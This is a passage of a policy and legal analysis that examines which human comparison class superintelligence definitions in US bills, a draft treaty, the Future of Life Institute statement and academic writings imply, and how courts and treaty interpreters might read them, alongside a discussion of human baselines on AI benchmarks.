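On the fifth question, a hundred models behind one chat window could well count as "artificial intelligence", the term S. 2938 uses in its definition of superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal define that term as technology that enables a device or software to do certain things. This is easy to miss because the bill also defines an "AI system" as a particular model, program or tool, which suggests that an official should test one model at a time, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't use that term. The phrase about easy modification also supports including connected models, because connecting existing models is often easier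 than training a new one.

The mention of decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour is also ambiguous. It may mean only that these three belong on the list of domains, in which case an AI could fail at all of them and still beat humans in most of the list. Or it may mean that the AI must equal humans in these three, however well it does in other domains. On the second reading, weakness in one of them can disqualify a system. GPT-5 would probably have failed this test, because it scored zero for storing new memories.

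#### Why "and" makes the human standard matter less

A definition that joins its conditions with "and" applies only once an AI meets all of them, while one that uses "or" applies as soon as the AI meets any of them. Suppose an AI meets the all-rounder standard in year 1, becomes autonomous and able to modify itself in year 5, becomes able to disempower humanity in year 6, and meets the specialist standard in year 8.

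| Form of the definition | Fires under the all-rounder standard | Fires under the specialist standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison alone | Year 1 | Year 8 | 7 years |
| Human comparison and autonomy and self-modification (S. 2938) | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Human comparison or ability to disempower humanity (the ban) | Year 1 | Year 6 | 5 years |

The added conditions in S. 2938 prevent a low human standard from triggering the bill in year 1. If autonomy came only in year 9, both standards would trigger it that year, and the choice of which humans to compare AI with would make no difference. The added clause in the ban prevents a high human standard from triggering it too late, but an official who applies the low standard still halts development in year 1.

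The extra conditions in S. 2938 are not equally hard to meet, so they don't give equal protection. The AI need only "potentially" have the capacity to modify itself, in ways that "could plausibly" get around human control, and an inventive lawyer could argue that many systems qualify. The protection therefore depends mostly on the first condition, long autonomous operation in open-ended environments. Hawley and Blumenthal don't specify how long the AI must operate. If officials accept a few hours, that condition will also be met early, and the bill will depend on the human comparison almost as much as the ban does.

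#### A definition that directs research

The duties in S. 2938 depend on the computing power used to train a system, whether or not the system is better than any human at anything. The bill does not prohibit building a superintelligence. A developer whose system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and other material on request. A developer who deploys such a system without complying must pay at least $1 million a day.

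The bill uses its definition of superintelligence only to set what the programme studies. The programme's staff would help Congress assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the bill as a welcome foundation but notes that it does not by itself prevent anyone from developing superintelligence too early.

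A mistake about the comparison class does less harm here than in a ban, because it produces a misleading report, and Congress can ask for a better one. It could still do some harm, because a report that superintelligence had arrived, when a model had only outscored every individual on total points, would reach people considering nationalisation. The simplest remedy is for the staff to report results under both standards. They can't formally redefine the term. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", subject to Congress's approval, but gives no such power for "artificial superintelligence".

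Neither bill had got far by the latest reports. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. A February 2026 copy of the entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists it as proposed but not enacted. The ban still had no bill number on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win Congress in November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to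 reintroduce it, and could then specify which humans they mean.

### How a US court might choose

Suppose Congress enacts the ban as the release words it, and prosecutors charge a developer whose model outperforms any one living person in most domains, though in nearly every domain the best specialist outperforms the model. The model meets the head-to-head version of the all-rounder standard but fails the specialist standard. The verdict depends on which standard applies, so the judge has to choose one.

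#### Ordinary meaning

American judges begin with the ordinary meaning of a law's words. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a man "carries" a gun that he keeps in the locked glove compartment of his truck. To interpret the word, the majority looked at dictionaries, the Bible and a large sample of newspaper articles.

A similar search for "human performance" would probably turn up references to both ordinary people and record-holders. The release contains both "performance", which fits what people typically do, and "capabilities", which fits what they can do at their best. "Capabilities" favours the specialist standard, because an AI that falls short of the best chemist has not exceeded human capabilities in chemistry.

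Sanders's own remarks favour the all-rounder standard. He told the Associated Press that he feared a superintelligence that "becomes smarter than human beings", and someone who calls one person smarter than another is comparing two whole people. But courts give little weight to what a sponsor tells reporters, and none of this appears in the definition.

The word that Congress is defining may matter more. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on another woman's car, mailbox and door knob. The law defined "chemical weapon" to cover almost any toxic substance, but the Supreme Court decided that it did not apply to her conduct, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. A developer could similarly argue that nobody would ordinarily call an AI superintelligent for being slightly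 better than an average adult. Business Today's *What is 'super intelligence'?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains, which is further evidence that people use the word to mean more than a slight advantage.

This argument has become a little weaker since September 2026, when the White House began to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. *Qué es la Superinteligencia y por qué Donald Trump ha rebautizado* (El Español, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order that month putting the term into official federal communications.

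#### Purpose and structure

Judges disagree about how much to consider a law's purpose, but most will read a definition together with the provisions around it. The ban's stated aim is to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Read broadly, that aim supports applying the ban early, because a ban that starts after control has been lost is useless. A prosecutor would therefore argue for a low standard.

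The structure of the bill gives the developer a good answer. The Sanders and Casar bill bans superintelligence permanently but pauses advanced AI only for a time, after which companies can build it under a charter. If the lower, all-rounder standard already covered most advanced systems, the department would have almost nothing left to charter. The bill also has a separate list of "precursor characteristics", which implies that superintelligence comes later. Judges try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. The strength of this argument depends on whether current advanced models already meet the all-rounder standard. If they are far from it, even that standard leaves room for charters.

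The second limb can support either a narrow or a broad reading of the first. A developer will argue that because the second limb concerns the end of human power, the first, which stands next to it, must describe something comparably extreme. A prosecutor will reply that Congress had no reason to write two limbs if both cover only extreme systems, so the first must cover some systems that cannot yet disempower anybody.

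A judge might also settle on a standard in between, comparing the AI with an ordinary practitioner in each field rather than the best in the world. Judges know similar standards from patent law, where an invention must not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the relevant field, and from malpractice law, where a doctor's conduct is compared with what a competent doctor would have done. A developer would find this almost as alarming as the all-rounder standard, because a system can equal an ordinary practitioner in most fields long before it rivals the best specialists.

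#### Lenity

The bill's summary sets the penalty at "not more than 20 years in prison" for individuals and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty for companies. Facing penalties this severe, the defence will certainly invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Here that favours the reading that bans fewer systems, which for the model in this example is the specialist standard, so the developer goes free.

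The rule of lenity is weaker than it sounds. The majority in *Muscarello* refused to use it because, in their view, it applies only when a court has tried everything else and can still do no more than guess what Congress intended. A judge who finds the bill's structure persuasive will therefore not use it. But the missing comparison class is a better case for lenity than most, because Congress would have left out one side of a comparison and the candidates for it differ by several standard deviations, whereas the two sides in *Muscarello* disagreed about the limits of a common verb's meaning.

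Lenity would also affect enforcement outside the criminal courts. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that a law with both criminal and civil uses must have the same meaning in both. If a court chose the specialist standard to spare a developer prison, the new department could not then use the all-rounder standard to order another company to destroy a model.

#### Vagueness

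The developer could go further and argue that the first limb is void. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough that ordinary people can understand what it forbids and the authorities cannot enforce it as they please. Enforcement could be arbitrary in the world of Ann, Ben and Cy, where the AI with three sixes passes one standard and fails the other. One prosecutor could charge its developer and another could decline, based on the same test results and the same words.

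*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the developer's best precedent. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of each crime and then decide how much risk was enough. The Supreme Court struck the provision down because it left both steps uncertain. A judge applying the ban would similarly have to imagine a "human" and then decide which domains to count.

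The government can cite the same decision in reply, because the Court said it was not questioning laws that apply a loose standard, such as "substantial risk", to what a defendant actually did. Here the developer trained a real model, which evaluators can test. The government's position would also be stronger if the bill punished only people who know that their system is superintelligent, because courts consider a lack of warning less serious when a conviction requires that the defendant knew the relevant facts. That requirement would do little to answer the second complaint, since a developer can know every test score and still not know whom the law compares the model with.

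A court that shares the developer's concern could narrow the limb instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague law against depriving others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks, which everyone agreed it covered. The equivalent clear case here is a system that beats the best human in most domains. Hardly anyone would deny that such a system exceeds human performance, unless it had a very serious gap elsewhere. So a vagueness challenge, too, would probably lead to the specialist standard if the court did not strike the limb down. The limb on disempowering humanity could survive either way, since it contains no comparison with humans, though the meaning of "sufficient capabilities" would also be disputed.

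In a criminal case, a court seems most likely to apply the specialist standard, relaxed to "most" domains. The main alternative is the ordinary practitioner standard. Little besides Sanders's remarks and the bill's broad purpose supports the all-rounder standard. This is a forecast about judges who have never seen such a case, and a court that took the danger very seriously might give more weight to purpose.

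Courts would not have to accept the new department's interpretation of the law. Judges often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law until the Supreme Court told them, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), to decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts will then respect the definition as long as it stays within that power. An official reading the clause should therefore check whether the bill lets the department define "artificial superintelligence" by rule. If it does, the department can specify which humans an AI must be compared with before any developer has to guess. Otherwise, the first reliable answer may come from a criminal trial.

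## Reading definitions that name all humans or the best experts

A department with the power to define "artificial superintelligence" could use an existing definition. Writers have compared machines with humans since the 1960s, and several specified which humans they meant. Some of these definitions can still be read as referring to either the best specialist in each field or the best single all-rounder, so a drafter should check before copying one.

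### Good's cleverest man

In one of the oldest definitions, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966; most writers date the article to 1965). "However clever" means that the machine must surpass even the cleverest people, not just average adults or ordinary professionals. The definition doesn't specify how to compare the machine with them.

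The phrase "all the intellectual activities" can be read in two ways. Ann, from the earlier table, scores 9, 3 and 3 in the three domains, and the AI scores 6 in each. If the phrase means everything Ann can do taken together, the AI surpasses her by 18 points to 15, and the definition sets the all-rounder standard. If it means each activity separately, the AI fails because Ann is better in domain 1. This second reading sets the specialist standard, because a machine that beats every person at every activity also beats the best person at each.

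Good's next sentence supports comparing the machine with people on each activity separately. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would start an "intelligence explosion". That doesn't follow if the machine only has a higher total score than any person, because it could still be worse at designing machines than the engineers who built it. The argument works only if the machine is better at design than the best designers, and arguably better than a whole team of them, since nobody designs a modern computer alone.

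A court reading a law that contained only the definition might never consider that argument. A drafter who borrows the sentence should replace "all the" with "each of the".

### Did Bostrom drop the best specialists?

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined the comparison class more clearly. It required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity all counted as fields. This is the specialist standard with a few exceptions and a large margin. "The best human brains" is better read as the best in each field than as a single group of geniuses whom the machine has to beat in all of them. The best physicists are seldom the best at social skills, so a machine that had beaten only physicists at social skills would not have beaten the best brains in that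 field.

Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but Bostrom says they don't qualify under this definition because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Yet he allows an ensemble of networked computers to count as one superintelligence, so a machine made of many parts may be compared with individual humans. The two US bills leave open whether several models can count together. Under Bostrom's definition, a hundred models behind one chat window could, provided they work as one intellect.

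Bostrom's definition in the second chapter of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, does not include the word "best". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

On its own, this wording allows a lower standard. "Dogs are heavier than cats" is true even though many cats outweigh a chihuahua, and similarly a system could exceed "humans" without exceeding all of them. The word "greatly" doesn't rule this out. A chess player rated 2,000 is greatly better than most people but would expect to score only about one point in a hundred games against a champion rated 2,800.

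Still, Bostrom probably assumed that the comparison was with the best specialists. He used the phrase "best human brains" again in later writing. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of his definitions, from the third chapter of the 2014 book. That definition again compares the machine with the best, the "best current human minds", but requires success only in "many very general cognitive domains", not virtually all. A drafter who wants both the best minds and nearly every domain has to use the 1998 wording.

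A survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 gives a hint of how other people understood the idea. They invited about 550 people, mostly AI researchers, and 170 responded. For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. They then estimated how soon it would be followed by a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This phrase has the same ambiguity as "outperforms every human in most domains".

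If "a typical human" means a typical member of each profession, the machine respondents had to assume could already outperform nearly any individual in most professions, because nobody practises more than a few. Under the head-to-head version, only the word "greatly" would separate the two machines. Yet the median respondent gave just a 10% chance of going from one to the other within two years. This is weak evidence that many respondents were thinking of the best professionals, because they may instead have thought that "greatly" alone would take years, or imagined a typical human with no training. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most".

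The share of domains a definition covers also affects the margin it implies. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of *Superintelligence*, includes the observation that a machine that reached human level in every skill would be far above it in many. A definition that covers "virtually all" domains therefore tends to imply a large lead in many of them, even without the word "greatly".

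### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

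The definition is in the introductory paragraph, which describes many AI companies as aiming to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The sentence that calls for the prohibition does not define the term.

The phrase "all humans" removes the ambiguity of "humans". If one chemist plans a synthesis better than the AI, the AI does not outperform all humans at that task. The word "tasks" matters too, because people are compared on one task at a time, and no single task combines all the others. To outperform all humans on a task, an AI must beat the best human at it, who is usually a different person for each task. This is the specialist standard, and it is slightly stricter than a comparison by domain, because the lawyer who is best at drafting contracts may not be the best at negotiating them, and the AI has to beat both.

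The order of the phrases mattered earlier because of the word "most". If both phrases contain "all", the order makes no difference, because the AI must beat every human on every task either way.

But the words "essentially all" make the statement ambiguous again. Suppose there are 300 tasks, and at each one a different person beats the AI while everyone else loses to it. The AI outperforms each person on at least 299 tasks, which is essentially all of them, but there is no task on which it outperforms all humans.

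The second description is much closer to ordinary English. If a runner came second in every race, behind a different rival each time, nobody would say she had outrun all her rivals in essentially all her races. A drafter who wants to avoid ambiguity can put the tasks first: "on essentially all cognitive tasks, the system significantly outperforms the best human".

"All humans" could also mean humanity combined, as in "the ship outweighs all its passengers." That reading would set a higher standard, because people working together can always give a task to whoever does it best. So under either reading, an AI must at least beat the best specialist in each field.

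"Significantly" usually means "by a lot", but a statistician can use it for a lead of any size that is unlikely to be due to chance. The signatories were addressing the public, so they more likely meant a large lead. A law would need to specify the size of the lead as a number.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice, with the United States and China leading a coalition of states. In their introduction, they describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An AI must therefore surpass humans at every cognitive task to qualify, but the definition again leaves open which humans it must surpass.

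Article II of the treaty text uses a different definition: ASI is any AI whose cognitive performance is "sufficiently superhuman" for it to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. This resembles the alternative test in the Sanders–Casar ban. It still compares AI with humans, but sets the threshold at the ability to destroy humanity. The drawback is that nobody can fully test that ability.

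Several duties depend on this definition. Under Article I, the parties may not develop or deploy ASI "by any means", must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so, and may not permit activities that materially advance toward it. The draft also defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating an ASI, and it restricts research that leads toward one.

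Most of the daily enforcement depends instead on counting computation:

| Operations used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ to train a model | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ to train a model | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
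| Less than 10²² to train a model | No approval needed |

The draft also bans concentrations of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Under a further clause in Article II, the parties will assume that developers who exceed the limits without authorisation are trying to build ASI. A state that catches a company using 10²⁵ operations therefore doesn't have to show that the resulting model would be smarter than anyone. During a monitored run, the coalition's technical body can also order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", without comparing the model with a human.

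Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about the meaning of words. For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

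Numerical thresholds can go out of date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s. Officials set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second and had to update it six times within a decade because computers improved. A fixed limit on the computation used to train AI goes out of date for a different reason: better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation, so the limit gradually permits more dangerous ones. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it.

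The definition of ASI still matters where the limits don't apply. If somebody found a way to build a dangerous system with fewer than 10²² operations, they wouldn't break any limit on training. A state relying on the ban on ASI itself would then have to show that the system could destroy humanity.

The choice of standard also matters for existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and they want people to keep access to current, safe applications. If a treaty defined ASI by the all-rounder standard, its ban on deploying ASI could cover some of those models.

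### How states would read a treaty

American judges have their own rules for reading statutes. For treaties, the usual starting point is Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the International Court of Justice treats as customary law. China is a party to the convention, and the United States, though not a party, accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

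Article 31 requires states to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its object and purpose. Suppose a treaty bans AI that "significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and two parties disagree about whether the ban covers a model that outscores every individual overall but trails the best specialist in every field.

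The ordinary meaning favours the party that wants to allow the model, because a model that trails the best chemist does not outperform all humans at chemistry. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that the ordinary meaning of a technical term may differ from the way experts use it. This risk is real if a treaty says only "superintelligence", but much smaller if it says "all humans".

The context includes the treaty's preamble and annexes. An annex that listed the tests, with a human score for each, would nearly settle whom an AI must beat.

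The party that wants to ban the model will appeal to the treaty's purpose and argue that a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe should apply early. An interpreter can use purpose to choose between meanings that the words allow, but cannot easily use it to read "all humans" as "any one human". Purpose would matter more if the treaty said only "humans". Even then it might not favour the lower standard, because a treaty can have more than one aim. The preamble of the MIRI draft mentions both preventing ASI and preserving access to the benefits of AI.

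Under the third paragraph of Article 31, an official should consider not only the text but also later agreements between the parties, and their practice in applying the treaty if it shows that they agree on what it means. If all the parties knowingly let companies sell models that outscore every individual, and treated those sales as lawful, that would be good evidence that they did not regard such models as superintelligence.

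The fourth paragraph gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. The MIRI draft's definition of ASI would be such a meaning, so a state could not replace it with the looser phrase in Scher and colleagues' introduction. The introduction is not part of the treaty and could count at most as preparatory work, which Article 32 of the convention lets states use mainly to confirm a reading or resolve a remaining ambiguity.

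Article 31 has no equivalent to the rule of lenity, a developer's best argument in a US criminal court. Some international lawyers would resolve any remaining doubt in favour of the state whose freedom the treaty restricts, but others dispute that such a principle exists.

A treaty between the United States and China would probably have an English and a Chinese text, and under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties both count equally unless the parties agree otherwise. The usual Chinese word for "human" in phrases like "human level" is *renlei*, which also means humankind. The Chinese text could therefore give some support to comparing an AI with all of humanity combined, even if the negotiators working in English had never considered that comparison.

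### Definitions that state the class openly

At "superhuman", the top level of the percentile scale in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a system outperforms 100% of humans. A system that does this across a wide range of non-physical tasks is ASI. From "competent" to "virtuoso", the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. The top level refers to "humans" instead of "skilled adults", but the standard is the same because the best human at a task must have the skill.

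Moving from the 99th percentile to 100% requires a large gain in skill. In a profession with a million members whose skill follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best member is about 4.8 above it. The gap between them is slightly larger than the gap between "competent" (the median) and "virtuoso" (the 99th percentile), and 10,000 people are still better than a system that has only just reached the 99th percentile. Replacing "the best" with "99% of professionals" to make a definition easier to measure therefore sets a much lower standard.

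The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses "top-expert-dominating AI" for a system that equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so matching them is enough despite the name. To count as ASI, an AI must lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. If the median professional chess player were rated 2,500 and the best 2,850, an ASI would need a rating of 2,850 + 2 × 350 = 3,550.

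This is the only definition here with a numerical margin, and the number depends on the scale. On an exam marked out of 100, if the median professional scores 90 and the best scores 99, an ASI would need to score 117. A regulator would have to use harder questions or measure something without a maximum, such as how quickly the system solves them.

A question about superintelligence on the forecasting website Metaculus requires an AI to perform any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in their domain. The fixed date keeps the standard from rising as people improve by working with AI tools. The tasks include physical ones, such as sport. The question also allows the AI to qualify by designing separate agents, for example one that plays football and another that performs brain surgery, so both the human side and the AI side can use a different specialist for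 each task.

Aguirre sets the highest standard in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, where he describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. On a task that one person does alone, such as proving a short theorem, a collection of people may do little better than its best member. A collection can do far better at designing an airliner because its members divide the work, so the standard for that task is well above what the best specialist can do.

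Aguirre's table of terms weakens this a little by allowing the superior performance to be in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". Taken literally, a system no better than human experts but a hundred times faster might qualify, and a developer or a prosecutor would read the "and/or" closely. Aguirre clearly means more than that, since he pictures, at a minimum, many AIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate very well.

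Even an author who pays attention to the comparison class can change it without noticing. Aguirre places "human-competitive" AI at the level of a typical professional in the chapter's main text, but at the average human level in the table. In tax law, the first standard would be a working accountant and the second would be someone who has never studied the subject.

His "full" AGI is close to what Metaculus calls superintelligence, apart from the physical tasks, so the table below gives the wording behind each label.

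| Text | Class named | Share of domains | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any man, however clever | All his intellectual activities, together or one by one | "Far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014, second chapter | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Bostrom, 2014, third chapter | The best current human minds | Many very general domains | "Greatly outperform" |
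| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Every human | Most professions | "Greatly surpasses" |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| Scher and colleagues, introduction | "Humans" | All cognitive tasks | "Substantially smarter" |
| Scher and colleagues, Article II | None, only "superhuman" | None | Enough to destroy humanity |
| Levels of AGI, top level | 100% of humans | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead |
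| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None, matching is enough |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the best human's lead over the median professional |
| Metaculus, superintelligence | The best humans in their domain | Any task humans could perform in 2021 | None, matching is enough |
| Aguirre, "full" AGI | Top human experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None, matching is enough |
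| Aguirre, superintelligence | Any collection of humans | All domains | "Far surpassing" |

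## Finding the human score to compare with

To apply any of these definitions, an official needs a human score to compare with the AI's, called the human baseline. The formulas assume that somebody has already measured it. In practice, the people who build AI tests choose whose score to publish, and their choice can decide whether an AI counts as better than "humans". In each row below, the AI beat one published human score and fell short of another on the same test.

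| Test | Human score the AI beat | AI score | Human score the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 34.5%, online workers | 43.9%, GPT-3 | 89.8%, estimated expert |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Just under 70%, recruited PhDs | 78%, o1 | 81.3%, original expert checkers |
| FrontierMath competition (hard mathematics) | 19%, average team | 22%, o4-mini | 35%, any of eight teams |
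| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | About 60%, average test-taker | 85%, Gemini Deep Think | 100%, "human panel" |

AI scores on the first three tests have since risen far beyond the ones shown.

### An expert who never sat the exam

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives two human scores for it. One comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, who got 34.5% right. With four options per question, guessing every time would get about 25% right. If the workers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about one answer in eight.

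Hendrycks and colleagues put expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, a figure that nobody scored but that they estimated from the real exams behind their questions. Where they could, they used the score at the 95th percentile of an exam's candidates, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such score, they made an educated guess.

The estimate is probably too low for the specialist standard, because one candidate in twenty does better. It is much too high for the all-rounder standard, because no single person ranks in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, psychology and all the other subjects.

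GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 43.9% overall, above the workers' average of 34.5%, but was below the expert level in every subject. Beating the average doesn't show that it met the all-rounder standard, because a well-read person could have scored far more than 43.9%. Applying that standard requires the highest score that any one person can reach across all 57 subjects, and neither figure is that score.

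### Scientists outside their own field

GPQA comes closer to separating the two standards, because it scores experts in a question's field separately from skilled people outside it. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard of AI tests, describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Skilled outsiders got 34%, even with more than half an hour to search the web.

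As a rough calculation from these two figures, suppose a chemist scores 65% in chemistry and 34% in both physics and biology. If the three fields count equally, the chemist averages 44%. An AI that scored 50% in every field would have a higher average than a typical chemist, physicist or biologist, but each of them would beat it in their own field. With 50 such fields instead of three, the chemist's average would fall to about 35%. The calculation uses typical experts, not the best ones, but it shows how little a specialist's advantage in one field adds to an average across many.

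Most reports of AI results use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI, the subset consists of questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that no more than one of three outsiders did. Choosing questions this way raises the experts' score on the subset and lowers the outsiders', so neither group's original answers fairly measure how well it would do on Diamond.

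OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its o1 model had beaten them. Press coverage quoted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts the experts at just under 70% and o1 at 78%. But LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, gives 81.3% for the original expert checkers on Diamond, which would put o1 below expert level. The recruits' score is probably fairer, because nobody had picked the questions to suit them.

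An official could easily look up the wrong human score. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* applies the 65% figure to the Diamond questions, although LabIndex lists it separately from the Diamond score. A system that scored 67% would be above one published "PhD expert" baseline and below two others. The discrepancy no longer matters for the newest models, because LabIndex lists the leaders at 93–94% in June 2026.

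### Counting a problem if anyone solves it

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to problems that challenge Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology meant to supply a human baseline. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours, with internet access, to solve 23 problems.

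The average team solved 19% of the problems, or between four and five. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five, and the strongest teams solved about six. Counting every problem that any team solved raises the human score to eight, or about 35%. This is a pooled human score, which credits humans with a task if anyone in a group solved it, or combines the best scores of different people. So o4-mini beat the average team but not the strongest teams or the pool, and about four problems separate the lowest of these scores from the highest.

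The case for pooling the teams' results is reasonable, because the harder problems came from four branches of mathematics and no team had experts in all four. The average therefore understates what a well-chosen team could do. But pooling gives humans eight attempts at each problem, one per team, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI therefore put human performance on the competition at about 20–30%, between the average and the pooled score.

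The human score also depends on the mix of problems. Reweighting the results to match the difficulty of the full FrontierMath set raised the average team to about 30% and the pool to 52%. The same correction gave o4-mini about 37%, but its measured score on the full set was only 19%, so the author doubted the correction.

Pooling would raise AI scores too. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2020 competition on an earlier set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. A regulator who compares one AI with a pool of humans gives only the humans this advantage.

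A pooled score, which counts a question as correct if anyone in the group gets it right, is usually stricter than the specialist standard. Suppose three tax lawyers each answer six out of ten questions correctly, and there is only one question that all three get wrong. The best specialist scores 6 but the pool scores 9, because pooling can use a different person for each question, while the specialist standard uses one person for each domain.

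Pooling also counts luck as skill. If ten equally able people each have a 20% chance of solving any given problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The pool's expected score is 89%, although no member's expected score is above 20%. A pool of a hundred such people would solve practically everything, so the pooled score partly reflects how many people the researchers invited.

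Experts can also combine their answers by agreeing on one. On a multiple-choice safety test that OpenAI gave its o1 models, the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus. A consensus score suits a definition that compares AI with a team, but it is too high a standard for one that compares it only with the best individual.

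### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC-AGI tests, created by François Chollet, contain puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2*, a web page by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that each evaluation task was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

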